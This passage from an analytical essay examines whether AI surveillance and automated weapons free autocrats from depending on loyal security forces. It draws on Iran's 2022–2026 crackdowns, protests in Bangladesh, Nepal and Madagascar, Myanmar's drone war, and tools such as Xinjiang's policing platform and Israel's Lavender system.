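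But a list of 510 people in a million would come to about 700,000 nationwide, far fewer than the 7.3 to 12.7 million people on China's watch lists now. Even the unchecked list of 10,000 in a million would be only slightly longer than the current ones. The party has lived with roughly that many suspects for years, so it doesn't need a system that is nearly always right. Cheap second checks would let it watch far fewer people, or watch the same number much more closely. On this point Anastasopoulos and Lian are too pessimistic about what better AI could do for an autocrat.

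Their point that people adapt to surveillance is harder to answer. A language model can probably catch new slang sooner than a list of banned words can, but it has little to analyze if people leave their phones at home and talk in person. Their point about officials who distort the data also still holds. Beijing might bypass those officials by collecting video and messages directly from the source, as Weber expects. But local police still decide whom to record as a troublemaker, and a model trained on their records will reproduce their exaggerations.

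Automated checks would have helped least in November 2022, because they can find only people who already intend to act. Pei told Cheung that the system's biggest limitation is that it monitors known threats and can't predict unknown ones. Many of the people who came out in Shanghai had probably not planned to protest before the fire, so a model analyzing everything they wrote the week before could have correctly classified them as not planning to protest. Similarly, most of the marchers in Leipzig in 1989 belonged to no opposition group.

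AI might have detected that the whole city was getting angrier, as the Stasi did in East Germany, but the leadership would still have had to decide whether to change its policy. AI might have been more useful to the party once people were in the street. If Pei is right about the first 24 hours, software that spotted the crowd and identified the people in it within minutes could have saved a lot of time, if someone in Shanghai was willing to act on a Saturday without waiting for Beijing.

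## Iran from 2022 to 2026

Iranians revolted in large numbers after Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died on 16 September 2022 in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her for allegedly wearing her hijab, or headscarf, improperly. Police and militiamen put the protests down that winter. The government then tried to enforce the dress code with cameras and text messages, which can reach far more women than patrols can. In January 2026 it faced a bigger revolt and survived by shooting thousands of people.

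### Cameras and the dress code

In April 2023 the police announced that cameras in public places would identify women without a hijab. Women in cars were the easiest to catch, because the software only had to read a number plate. The car's owner received a warning by text and later an order to leave the car parked for a set time. Repeat offenders could lose the car. According to police figures collected by Amnesty International, in the first two months the police sent almost a million warnings and more than 130,000 orders to stop driving, and confiscated 2,000 cars.

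In 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran described several newer tools. Police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report vehicles, including taxis and ambulances, that were carrying unveiled women. The authorities also flew drones over Tehran and installed facial recognition at the gate of a university there.

Nobody has measured the effect of these tools as carefully as Beraja and colleagues measured facial recognition in China, but many women clearly kept going out unveiled. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the authorities closed at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other businesses between June and October 2025 for serving women without a hijab. In October a Tehran official announced that 80,000 trained volunteers would watch for offenders in public, which suggests that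 the cameras had done little to change women's behaviour.

Iran may have had more trouble punishing people who broke the hijab rules than identifying them with cameras. Parliament had passed a harsher hijab law, but in early 2026 the president had still not signed it. The police could confiscate 2,000 cars, but confiscating a million might have set off another revolt like the one in 2022.

Anastasopoulos and Lian compare such systems to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching at any moment. They think autocrats gain a lot of obedience by bluffing about what AI can detect, and lose it once people see the system fail. The bluff is hard to keep up when enforcing a dress code, because every passer-by can see an uncovered head. A woman who sees ten others walk past a camera with their heads uncovered, and hears of no punishment, has reason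 to do the same.

### Phones and the internet

In October 2022 the news site The Intercept published documents from an Iranian mobile operator about a system called SIAM. It lets officials track a phone, list the people its owner calls and force it onto a slow network where most apps stop working. The documents describe what the system can do but not how often officials use it.

A simpler method, deactivating SIM cards, is better documented. After Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, the authorities did this to journalists and human rights defenders who had criticised the government online. The UN investigators found that the authorities acted without a court order and that the victims lost access to banking as well as calls. Some had to delete posts or publish support for the government to get their numbers back. Deactivating SIM cards takes very little labour and creates no prisoners whose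 detention could prompt protests, but it works only against people the state has already identified.

The government can also turn off the internet for everyone, as it did in November 2019 and June 2025. Simon Migliano, an analyst of internet censorship, estimated that a shutdown costs Iran's economy $1.56 million an hour. In October 2025 parliament made it a crime to own an unlicensed Starlink terminal, which connects to the internet by satellite. A court can impose the death penalty if it decides that the owner is an "enemy agent".

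### The uprising of January 2026

On 28 December 2025 electronics sellers in central Tehran closed their shops because Iran's currency, the rial, had fallen to a record low. Annual inflation was 42 per cent, and food cost 72 per cent more than a year earlier. Merchants in the Grand Bazaar joined the strike the next day and students the day after that. Protests soon reached all 31 provinces, and demands about prices turned into demands for an end to the Islamic Republic.

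President Masoud Pezeshkian at first called for talks with the protesters. But Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, outranked him and controlled the security forces. Those forces killed at least 28 people in eight provinces between 31 December and 3 January. On 3 January Khamenei said rioters should be "put in their place".

Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called on people to protest together on the evening of 8 January. The UN investigators write that millions took to the streets. An unnamed European diplomat estimated that 1.5 million people protested in Tehran on the 8th and five million across the country by the 9th. By ten o'clock on the evening of the 8th the government had cut off the internet, and it also shut down mobile phones and landlines. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to act "without any restraint". Witnesses in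 Tehran and two nearby cities saw them fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds.

The reported death toll rose abruptly. Iran Human Rights' *Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests* (2026) reports at least 51 protesters killed in the first thirteen days. The group's *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* attributes at least 3,379 deaths to the five days from 8 to 12 January.

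The shutdown came too late to prevent the crowds from forming, because people already knew when to come out, but it hid what happened next. In 1989, television had shown East Germans that 70,000 marchers in Leipzig had gone home unharmed. Iranians could not see how many people were marching in other cities, or learn whether any police unit had refused to shoot. The blackout also hid the killing, and news of it might have frightened some people and enraged others, so the blackout's separate effect on turnout is hard to judge.

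The shooting and the blackout together ended the protests within days. The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026) records much smaller numbers from 11 to 13 January, and only one protest between the 14th and the 28th.

Cameras had not kept people at home, but surveillance was probably more useful to the government after the crowds had gone, when footage could be used against those who had been there. Security forces reportedly seized camera footage and searched phones at checkpoints for pictures of the protests. By mid-February, a human rights group estimated that security forces had arrested more than 50,000 people.

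### How many people died

The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. They come from the government, from Iran Human Rights, from the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) and from news organisations, including Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Official announcement of 21 January; includes security personnel |
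| Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 protesters | Cases it verified directly or through two independent sources, plus health ministry data for 8 to 12 January |
| HRANA | 6,872, with 11,280 more cases under investigation | Case-by-case checks through a network inside Iran |
| CBS News | About 20,000 | Two sources inside Iran |
| Iran International | More than 36,500 on 8 and 9 January alone | Documents from sources inside Iran |

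Iran Human Rights explains its method in *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression*, and HRANA described its own to the news agency AFP, whose report The New Arab carried. HRANA's count deserves the most weight because HRANA checks each death separately. Gulf News' *Death toll from a crackdown on protests in Iran 'at least 5,000'* (2026) also notes that HRANA was accurate in earlier unrest, while the government has undercounted before. HRANA's verified total later passed 7,000.

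If HRANA confirmed every case it was still investigating, its total would be about 18,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, which would mean that some 12,000 deaths had not reached HRANA's files. That is possible, because HRANA's staff is small and the authorities threatened bereaved families to keep them quiet. But the highest figures rest on unnamed officials and unpublished documents. Fox News notes that nobody has independently verified the figure of 36,500 deaths, and Iran International had earlier reported about 12,000 for the same two days. A toll between 7,000 and 20,000 seems most likely, although a higher one can't be ruled out.

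Even the government's figure is far higher than those for earlier crackdowns. Iran International gives figures from 324 named victims to 1,500 deaths for November 2019, and 540 to 600 for the protests after Amini's death.

### Who fired and who refused

On the night of 8 January the government sent out police special forces, the Revolutionary Guards, armed Basij members and plainclothes agents. The Islamic Republic created the Revolutionary Guards in 1979 as a military force separate from the regular army, to protect itself. The Basij is their volunteer militia. The commander of the police special forces later said that the police had used only water cannon, paintball guns and stun grenades.

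Foreign fighters also came to Iran. Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026) puts their number at more than 800, from Lebanon's Hezbollah and several Iraqi militias, while an Iraqi source told CNN that nearly 5,000 Iraqis had crossed the border. A witness in Karaj, near Tehran, heard men in the security forces speaking Arabic. But Iran's own security forces number in the hundreds of thousands, so even 5,000 foreigners would have been a small addition, and Iranians probably did most of the shooting. Bahrain's king, by contrast, relied on foreigners for much of his police force.

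A few members of the security forces refused to fire on protesters. A Kurdish human rights group said on 8 January that the authorities had arrested "dozens" of security personnel for this in the western city of Kermanshah, according to IntelliNews' *Iranian regime reaching out to the regular army*. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post mentions what may be the same incident, but with "several" arrests, and adds that conflict monitors had seen no other case by then. It also mentions a young soldier, Javid Khales, whom a court reportedly sentenced to death for refusing to shoot, though nobody outside Iran has been able to check his case.

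Other men may have stayed away quietly. One member of the Revolutionary Guards said through an intermediary that he had not reported for work since 8 January because of severe depression, according to a separate Jerusalem Post article. The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat* quotes the Guards' own intelligence service as saying it was "dealing with possible acts of abandonment". The blackout would have hidden many small refusals from the outside world, but not a regiment changing sides in a large city, and there is no good evidence that one did.

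RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* reaches a similar conclusion because the government had little need to call on elite units of the Guards. It would have needed them if ordinary units had been refusing orders on a large scale.

This obedience has several plausible explanations. In RAND's *Protests in Iran* (2026), one analyst stresses that the security forces are led by veterans of the brutal war with Iraq in the 1980s, and another stresses that these forces are several separate bodies. If one had mutinied, the others could still have put the mutiny down. The Guards also own large businesses, and Basij members get help with university places and jobs. Many of these men had taken part in the killings of 2019 and 2022 and could expect trials or revenge if the government fell. Some had lost colleagues that month. An earlier HRANA count of 6,126 dead, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), included 214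 members of the security forces.

None of this required weapons that fire without a human operator. A police officer told Time that he worked for money, "not to kill people", and that everyone at his station thought the regime was collapsing. Even if most policemen felt the same, the government needed only enough men who were willing to kill.

### The war and after

Students began protesting again on 21 February, when the new term started. A week later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their airstrikes killed Khamenei. On 8 March the government announced that his son Mojtaba would succeed him. President Trump and Pahlavi had encouraged Iranians to overthrow the government, and some people celebrated Khamenei's death in the streets. Most stayed indoors. Bombs were falling, and the police had promised to treat protesters as enemies. People chanted against the government from their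 windows at night, and in several videos security forces fire at the windows.

The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but fighting resumed on 8 July. The government kept the internet blackout in place after the April ceasefire and offered some professions a privileged connection. A nurses' organisation and a society of graphic designers refused the offer because everyone else would still be cut off.

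The largest protest since January took place on 17 November in Abdanan, a mostly Kurdish town in the west. After a bus crash killed 13 oil workers, about 1,000 people gathered to demand that local company officials resign. Euronews' *Bus crash protest in Iran turns into anti-regime demonstration* (2026) reports that the crowd soon began protesting against the government itself. Security forces dispersed the crowd and detained several people. Al-Monitor's *Bus crash protest in Abdanan tests Iran’s hold after war and crackdown* (2026) notes that the town had also been a flashpoint in January. The Islamic Republic was still in power in early December.

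Iran in 2026 shows why it helps to distinguish between state capacity, the ruler's security and popular leverage. State capacity fell, because the government could not protect its currency, its airspace or its own commanders. The ruler was not secure either, since a foreign air force killed him. Yet popular leverage did not recover, because the armed men in the streets kept obeying whoever gave the orders. The state was still very hard for its own people to remove, even though it was poor, bombed and hated.

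### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar

Three other governments fell to protests between August 2024 and October 2025 because their soldiers would not defend them, so the protesters did not have to defeat an army.

In July 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence fighters. Police, paramilitaries and supporters of the ruling party attacked them. The government cut off the internet on 18 July, restored mobile data only after ten days, and sent the army to enforce a curfew. The UN human rights office later estimated that up to 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August. The army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, was related by marriage to the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, but on the night of 4 August he and his generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians. Hasina fled to India the next day.

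Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, and young people angry about corruption protested. Police shot 19 people dead on 8 September. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army rescued ministers by helicopter but did not fight for the government. That night the army took control of the streets, and it then hosted talks on an interim leader.

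Madagascar's protests began on 25 September 2025 over cuts to water and electricity. Security forces killed more than 20 people in the first days, by the UN's count. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and supplies, told other troops not to shoot and joined the crowds in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and within a week a CAPSAT colonel had become president. Rajoelina's fall was as much a case of the guard problem as a popular victory, because the same unit had helped put him in power in 2009.

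Selection within the force seems to explain the difference better than recruitment does. Iran could give the worst work to men it had picked for their beliefs, while the other three governments had no comparable ideological army alongside the regular one. Recruitment doesn't explain the difference on its own, because Bangladesh and Nepal have volunteer armies, while Iran uses conscripts in its police, its army and even the Guards.

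Iran's Guards had financial reasons to stay loyal to their government, but Bangladesh's soldiers also earn well on peacekeeping missions for the UN, which objected to shooting protesters. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, later said his office had warned the army that it could lose this work if it joined the repression. The army denied receiving such a warning.

Iran's commanders also had more to lose if their government fell. Bangladesh's generals could abandon Hasina and expect to keep their army, because the police had done much more of the killing. CAPSAT's officers could expect promotion. Commanders in the Revolutionary Guards could expect neither, since protesters wanted to abolish the system that the Guards exist to defend.

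Armed machines would therefore have made more difference in Dhaka than in Tehran. Iran's rulers already had enough people willing to shoot. Hasina's police were willing, but she also needed the army, and a drone force controlled by her office might have let her do without it.

### What happened in other campaigns

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. In their 2008 study they reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. The figure must refer to odds, since plenty of campaigns succeed without defections. If a campaign without defections had a 10 per cent chance of success, or odds of one to nine, multiplying those odds by 46 would give a similar campaign with defections a chance of about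 84 per cent.

That is still an enormous difference, but defections don't cause all of it. Soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that already looks likely to fall, so some defections result from the campaign's success. Bangladesh's generals decided after three weeks in which killing had only made the crowds larger. In Iran the worst of the shooting was over in a few days, so wavering soldiers had much less time to learn what others would do.

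Iran may also be a third exception to Chenoweth's finding that governments do not survive campaigns in which 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. That would be just over three million of Iran's roughly 90 million people, and the diplomat put the number of protesters at five million. But one unnamed official is weak evidence for such a claim. The finding also describes only past campaigns, so it is a poor guide to whether a government prepared to kill thousands of people in two nights would survive.

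Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent in the 2010s. This may be because the weaker dictatorships had already fallen, leaving the tougher ones. Rulers have also learned from one another how to divide movements and keep their officers loyal.

Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the campaigns themselves. The average campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. Newer movements rely more on street marches and less on strikes, and more of them have a violent fringe, which makes soldiers less willing to change sides. Social media can bring out a crowd before anyone has built an organisation to negotiate or keep a strike going, and it gives the police a record of who took part.

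In this account, digital repression may keep campaigns small, as Dragu and Lupu's model would predict, and it helps governments arrest participants afterwards. But armed rebellions also did worse in the 2010s, when about 8 per cent succeeded, compared with a long-run average of 26 per cent. Surveillance of phones and social media is unlikely to explain all of that.

The cases since 2024 also suggest that control of the internet doesn't decide the outcome. Iran and Bangladesh both shut it down during the killing, but only Iran's government survived. Nepal's ban on social media helped start the revolt that brought its government down. Iran's January protests had the large numbers that Chenoweth found most movements now lack, and shopkeepers went on strike. But the protesters didn't win over the soldiers, and there was no long stoppage in the oil fields like the one that helped bring down the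 shah.

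## Myanmar since the 2021 coup

Iran's security forces ended the January 2026 revolt within days. Myanmar's army was just as willing to shoot protesters after it overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government on 1 February 2021, and it had killed more than 500 people by the end of March. But many protesters took up arms, and by late 2024 the army no longer had firm control of most of the country. It has since won back a small part of what it lost, partly with the kind of drones its opponents had used first. Of recent cases, Myanmar comes closest to the sequence in which a state weakens as a technology spreads, then recovers once it has the technology too.

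### An army short of men

Ethnic armed groups have fought for autonomy in Myanmar's border regions for decades. After the coup, protesters formed hundreds of new units, known as People's Defence Forces (PDFs). Many have ties to the National Unity Government, a rival government set up by lawmakers ousted in the coup.

Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, puts the army's strength at 350,000, but other estimates are far lower. In 2023 the analyst Ye Myo Hein estimated that the army had about 150,000 personnel, 70,000 of them combat soldiers, and that at least 21,000 had died, deserted or defected since the coup. The army was too unpopular to find enough volunteers to replace them.

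Most deserters left alone or in small groups, and no regiment changed sides as the Volynsky Regiment did in Petrograd. Soldiers' families often live on the bases, which makes leaving harder. This slow loss doesn't bring down a government overnight, but it leaves fewer soldiers to hold the same number of posts. By 2024 large numbers were surrendering together. MoeMaKa's *Myanmar’s Political and Military Situation and Strategy* (2026) reports that hundreds to thousands of soldiers surrendered in northern Shan State and Rakhine State, including officers as senior as brigadier general.

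The army's worst defeats began on 27 October 2023 with Operation 1027, in which three ethnic armed groups (the Arakan Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army and the Kokang group MNDAA) attacked its positions in northern Shan State, near China. Other groups then launched offensives elsewhere. According to ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces’ Control Areas Expanded* (2025), the army lost 91 towns between November 2023 and August 2024. By late 2024 it had stable control of only 21 per cent of the country, by a BBC estimate that Arnold cites.

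### What cheap drones did to isolated garrisons

The PDFs began with very few guns and little ammunition. They made roadside bombs from fertiliser, which could destroy a truck but were useless against a fortified post. Their first known drone attack was in December 2021, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by ACLED, a group that collects data on armed conflicts. Fighters bought Chinese drones designed for photography or crop spraying and fitted them with small bombs. They learned how from online videos and made some of the parts with 3D printers. In 2023 an agricultural drone cost about $3,000.

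The army had spent decades building thousands of fortified positions, many of them on hilltops. Attackers on foot had to climb towards machine guns, and the rebels had few heavy weapons to drive the defenders out. A drone could drop a mortar round straight into a trench. Soldiers sheltering from the bombs could not easily man their guns or counterattack, so rebel infantry could surround the post and overrun it. Some groups that had run out of bombs flew unarmed drones over bunkers to wear down the men inside. By 2023 the army was leaving parts of the countryside and gathering its men in towns and along highways.

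Arnold estimates that drones dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions during Operation 1027. One soldier who retreated told ACLED that they fell "one batch after another like rain". Resistance fighters took control of the eastern town of Shadaw without a firefight.

ACLED recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups up to mid-2025, but this count leaves out much of the heaviest use. ACLED counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event, and strikes during a ground battle as part of the battle.

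Still, drones only partly explain the capture of the 91 towns. The PDFs had used them for almost two years without capturing many towns. The breakthrough came when older groups with more money, experienced officers and trained infantry bought drones in bulk and planned a joint attack on an exhausted army. They also captured artillery as they advanced and used it in the next battle. According to *Myanmar’s war to nowhere* (Michaels, 2025), a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), parts of China's security establishment supported the offensive because they wanted to close down online scam centres on the border.

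### How the army recovered

The army had drones before the rebels did. It started using them in 2014 and used them to watch protesters in 2021. But it had only small numbers of expensive military models, which it used mostly for reconnaissance, and its jets could already bomb any part of the country. After Operation 1027 it copied the rebels. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China, and that July, about two and a half years after the first rebel drone attack, it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare.

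By May 2025, ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strikes by the army, which killed at least 191 people, including at least 158 civilians. In the northern town of Bhamo, drones with thermal cameras helped the garrison hold out against an attack that began in December 2024. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* attributes 40 drone strikes to the army and 12 to the PDFs, in a count up to 25 February 2026.

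The army also learned to jam rebel drones. A jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so the drone crashes, flies home or hovers until its battery runs out. By 2025 almost all major bases had jammers that could block four frequency channels up to a kilometre away, while most rebel drones could use only three. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting without drones.

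Lost drones also became harder to replace. China restricted exports of drones and their parts in late 2024 at the army's request. With borders closed and Myanmar's currency falling, the price of an agricultural drone rose to about $6,250.

Conventional air power grew at the same time. ACLED counted 197 air strikes by the military in the first five months of 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in 2025. The air force also started using paramotors, motorised paragliders from which soldiers drop bombs by hand. ACLED figures in The Guardian (2026) show two paramotor incidents in 2024 and 353 in 2025. Paramotors are cheap but not automated, since each one needs a soldier willing to fly it.

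In February 2024 the government began to enforce conscription. Michaels estimates that it had called up 60,000 to 80,000 men by August 2025. If Ye Myo Hein's figure of 70,000 combat soldiers was about right, the conscripts may have nearly doubled the army's fighting strength. The army used them to rebuild the mobile divisions that it sends wherever it wants to attack.

Michaels found no case of mass desertion or defection among the conscripts, even though they were serving an unpopular government. Some were desperately poor and valued a reliable salary, and the pro-military party recruited thousands with cash. ACLED, however, wrote in July 2025 that conscription was still not producing enough soldiers. Both may be right, because attacking one town at a time takes far fewer men than garrisoning a whole country.

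China's help to the army went well beyond drones. Beijing had concluded that the army might collapse, endangering Chinese investments, including oil and gas pipelines to the Indian Ocean. According to *Misreading Myanmar's War* (Myers, 2026), many PDFs had obtained their weapons indirectly from the United Wa State Army, an ethnic armed group that depends on China. The Wa bought arms in China and passed them to the groups behind Operation 1027, which passed some on to the PDFs. Beijing pressed the Wa to stop, and by early 2025 they had agreed. In April 2025 the MNDAA handed the city of Lashio back to the army under a deal that China brokered and monitored. The Ta'ang group signed a ceasefire that October and agreed to give up two more towns.

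### What the army has regained

By June 2026 the army had retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026). Other monitors count differently. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* gives 17 by mid-May, and ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) gives about 27 by July.

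The 22 towns the army has retaken are more than a fifth of those it lost, but it has regained only 9 per cent of the lost land. The army has concentrated on towns and the roads between them, where artillery, aircraft and drones have fixed targets. In the countryside, rebels can scatter and go back to staging ambushes. In late May, 39 per cent of the country was still outside the army's control, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces’ Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026).

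The army has continued to advance since then. In November 2026 it said it had captured a regional headquarters of the National Unity Government and ten other bases in the south. ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) notes that nobody could confirm this independently, but nobody had disputed it. State newspapers said on 2 December that the army had retaken three villages in Rakhine from the Arakan Army, according to the Burmese news organisation DVB (2026).

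The army is still much weaker than before the coup. Michaels (2026) notes in *War by other means* that between 2010 and 2020 the army repelled every joint offensive by an alliance that included the three groups behind Operation 1027. Those groups later drove the army out of large areas. Myanmar is now somewhat less weak than it was, but it is still far from the very strong state that the claim about automated repression predicts.

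Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, has done better than the state he rules. He became president in April 2026 after elections that covered only 236 of 330 townships. Under him the army suffered some of the worst defeats in its history, but his senior commanders did not remove him. Michaels says they feared that a coup within the army would destroy its unity. Michaels also thinks that the new parliament and the pro-military party give Min Aung Hlaing's rivals new ways to challenge him.

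### How much did machines contribute?

Machines probably had little to do with the end of the rebels' great advance. About nine-tenths of the towns the army has lost fell in the ten months to August 2024. The army had only just bought its agricultural drones by then, and few conscripts can have finished training. The groups behind Operation 1027 had taken most of the territory they wanted. Arnold says that by the end of 2024 they held nearly all their home areas and had made no major push into central Myanmar, partly because of Chinese pressure.

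Why the army was able to retake towns is less clear. In the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*, rebel sources attribute the turning point to the combination of new recruits, drones and air strikes. Arnold also gives drones a large role, in attacks that combined them with artillery, aircraft and infantry. Myers considers China's intervention the most important cause, and ranks divisions among the rebels and their shortage of arms above drones and conscription.

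The fighting in Falam, a town near the Indian border, supports Myers's view. Resistance fighters captured the town's last army base in April 2025, using small arms instead of drones because the garrison had kept its jammers running. A year later they lost the town after six months of shelling, air strikes and infantry attacks, and the retreating fighters blamed a shortage of ammunition.

The war against the Arakan Army suggests the same thing. China has less influence over the Arakan Army than over the groups on the Chinese border, and the Arakan Army still holds nearly all of Rakhine against the same army with the same kinds of drones. But it is also the strongest rebel group, and mountains separate it from the army's main bases. It can also counter drones. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that it brought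 down large drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base.

The army regained only three of the 22 towns through Chinese mediation and took the other 19 by force. Myers's argument could still hold, because the ceasefires also freed soldiers to attack elsewhere, and the rebels they attacked had less ammunition. China's role was probably the most important single cause, but conscripts, drones and Chinese help all arrived within about a year, so nobody can measure their separate effects.

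There is clearer evidence on whether machines replaced people, and it suggests they did not. After buying thousands of drones, the army called up tens of thousands of soldiers. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* found that abductions linked to conscription rose by 26 per cent in 2025. A drone can help drive defenders out of a town, but soldiers still have to occupy it and hold the road behind them.

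The army has replaced soldiers with drones on a small scale. In Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026), resistance officials say the army turned to exploding drones south of Myawaddy in November after losing many infantrymen. Stray shells had also landed in Thailand and drawn warnings from its government, so the drones were replacing artillery as well as men.

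Surveillance may even have helped the army find more soldiers. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) describes how the army uses a tracking system, AI cameras and identity databases to find dissidents. By its own figures, the military detained more than 20,000 people between 2024 and May 2026 for what they had posted online. The same databases could help it find men avoiding conscription. If so, automated repression would make the state better at forcing people to serve but no less dependent on them.

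Young people can still leave, as East Germans did in 1989. Thousands of men have gone into hiding, fled abroad or joined the rebels, and ACLED thinks emigration is already limiting the army's ability to fight. This gives the population some leverage over the army, although it does little for those who can't get out.

### Do cheap drones weaken states?

*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, predicts that cheap drones guided by AI would weaken some states and strengthen others. Large states have relied on distance to protect their bases and power stations, but the essay argues that these drones will let small groups attack such places from far away. Governments in fragile regions would then lose control of territory to warlords or private companies. Richer states might survive by watching their people more closely and hardening their borders, which could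 turn them into police states.

Its main examples, both from June 2025, are Israel's drone attack on Iranian air defences and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers. Israel and Ukraine are states with capable intelligence services, so these attacks are poor evidence of what a small group could do.

Myanmar is a better test of the argument and partly supports it. Cheap drones helped break a decades-long military stalemate, and more than a third of the country remains outside the army's control. But the groups that gained most already had armies, territory and money, while smaller groups struggled once they met jammers. Attacks far behind the lines also achieved less than the essay would suggest. In November 2024, after almost a year of planning, resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and an army base in the central town of Meiktila. They damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories.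 Arnold concludes that such raids were never regular enough to keep the army's jets on the ground.

Dragu and Lupu remark that governments are sometimes slower to learn how to use a new tool, but can often put huge resources into it once they do. The army's recovery fits this pattern. The rebels had a head start of about two and a half years, and within another year the army was overtaking them. However, Dragu and Lupu were writing about digital technology and political organising rather than war, and Myanmar's army was slow partly because it already had jets.

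The army also got many of its resources from abroad. Arnold writes that Russia supplied over $400 million worth of arms in the first two years after the coup and China an estimated $267 million. The army's great advantage over the rebels was that its neighbours still regarded it as a government. It could ask China to stop exporting drone parts, while the rebels had to smuggle them. A government without such foreign support might never catch up, and one that relies on it gives its suppliers some of the leverage its people lost.

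The army's lead in drones may not last either. Jammers cut the radio link to the pilot, so they can't stop a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable or one that can find its target by itself. Resistance groups had still not adopted fibre-optic drones in 2025, when both sides in Ukraine were using them, but Arnold expects that they will. That could give them another head start, though probably a shorter one, because the army now has a drone directorate, factories and Russian advisers who know how such drones work.

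## Police and soldiers replaced by machines

As of late 2026, no state has automated its security forces. Machines do most of the surveillance, but people still make the arrests and hold territory. Myanmar's army, for example, bought thousands of drones and still had to conscript tens of thousands of men.

### What machines can do so far

| Task | Who does it in late 2026 | What people still do |
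|---|---|---|
| Watching | Mostly machines | Decide whom to look for and check the matches |
| Choosing whom to arrest | People aided by machines | Approve the names, sometimes in seconds |
| Arresting | People | Almost everything |
| Dispersing a crowd | People, sometimes aided by remote-controlled machines | Give the order and fire |
| Holding territory | People aided by machines | Occupy the ground, and steer, supply and repair the machines |

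London's Metropolitan Police parks vans in busy streets and uses cameras on them to compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. By the force's own figures, in the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces, officers made 962 arrests, and there were ten false alarms. That is about one false alarm per 300,000 faces, far below the one in a hundred that Anastasopoulos and Lian assumed, though matching a face to a photograph is much easier than working out who is planning a revolt.

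Software also suggests whom to arrest. Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools their data on residents. In one week of June 2017 it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. The authorities locked up about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to internment camps and detaining another 706 as criminal suspects, according to internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019.

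*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares that platform with five systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. It finds that officials often ignore the procedures meant to keep a human in control, and that the features that make abuse easier occur in democracies too. One of the systems is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an air strike. The army denies that it let software choose targets and says analysts checked each one. If the officers' account is right, they could have refused to approve a strike but seldom considered refusing.

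Making arrests is the task that machines are furthest from taking over. Chinese police robots have no authority to do it, and the nearest example comes from a war. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers without infantry. Drones and a ground robot carrying explosives had attacked their position, and when a second robot approached, the survivors held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender. Drones then led them to the Ukrainian lines. The robots did not have to restrain anyone, because the soldiers expected to die if they stayed. A government willing to kill people who resist arrest could therefore use much cruder machines than one that wants its suspects alive.

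The Israeli army dropped tear gas from drones during the Gaza border protests of 2018. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that it had also mounted remote-controlled guns above a refugee camp in the West Bank. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. AI keeps them aimed at a target, and a soldier decides when to shoot. Such weapons may reduce defection even though a person still operates them. Women in Petrograd pleaded face to face with soldiers in 1917, but protesters can't do that with a soldier who watches them on a screen.

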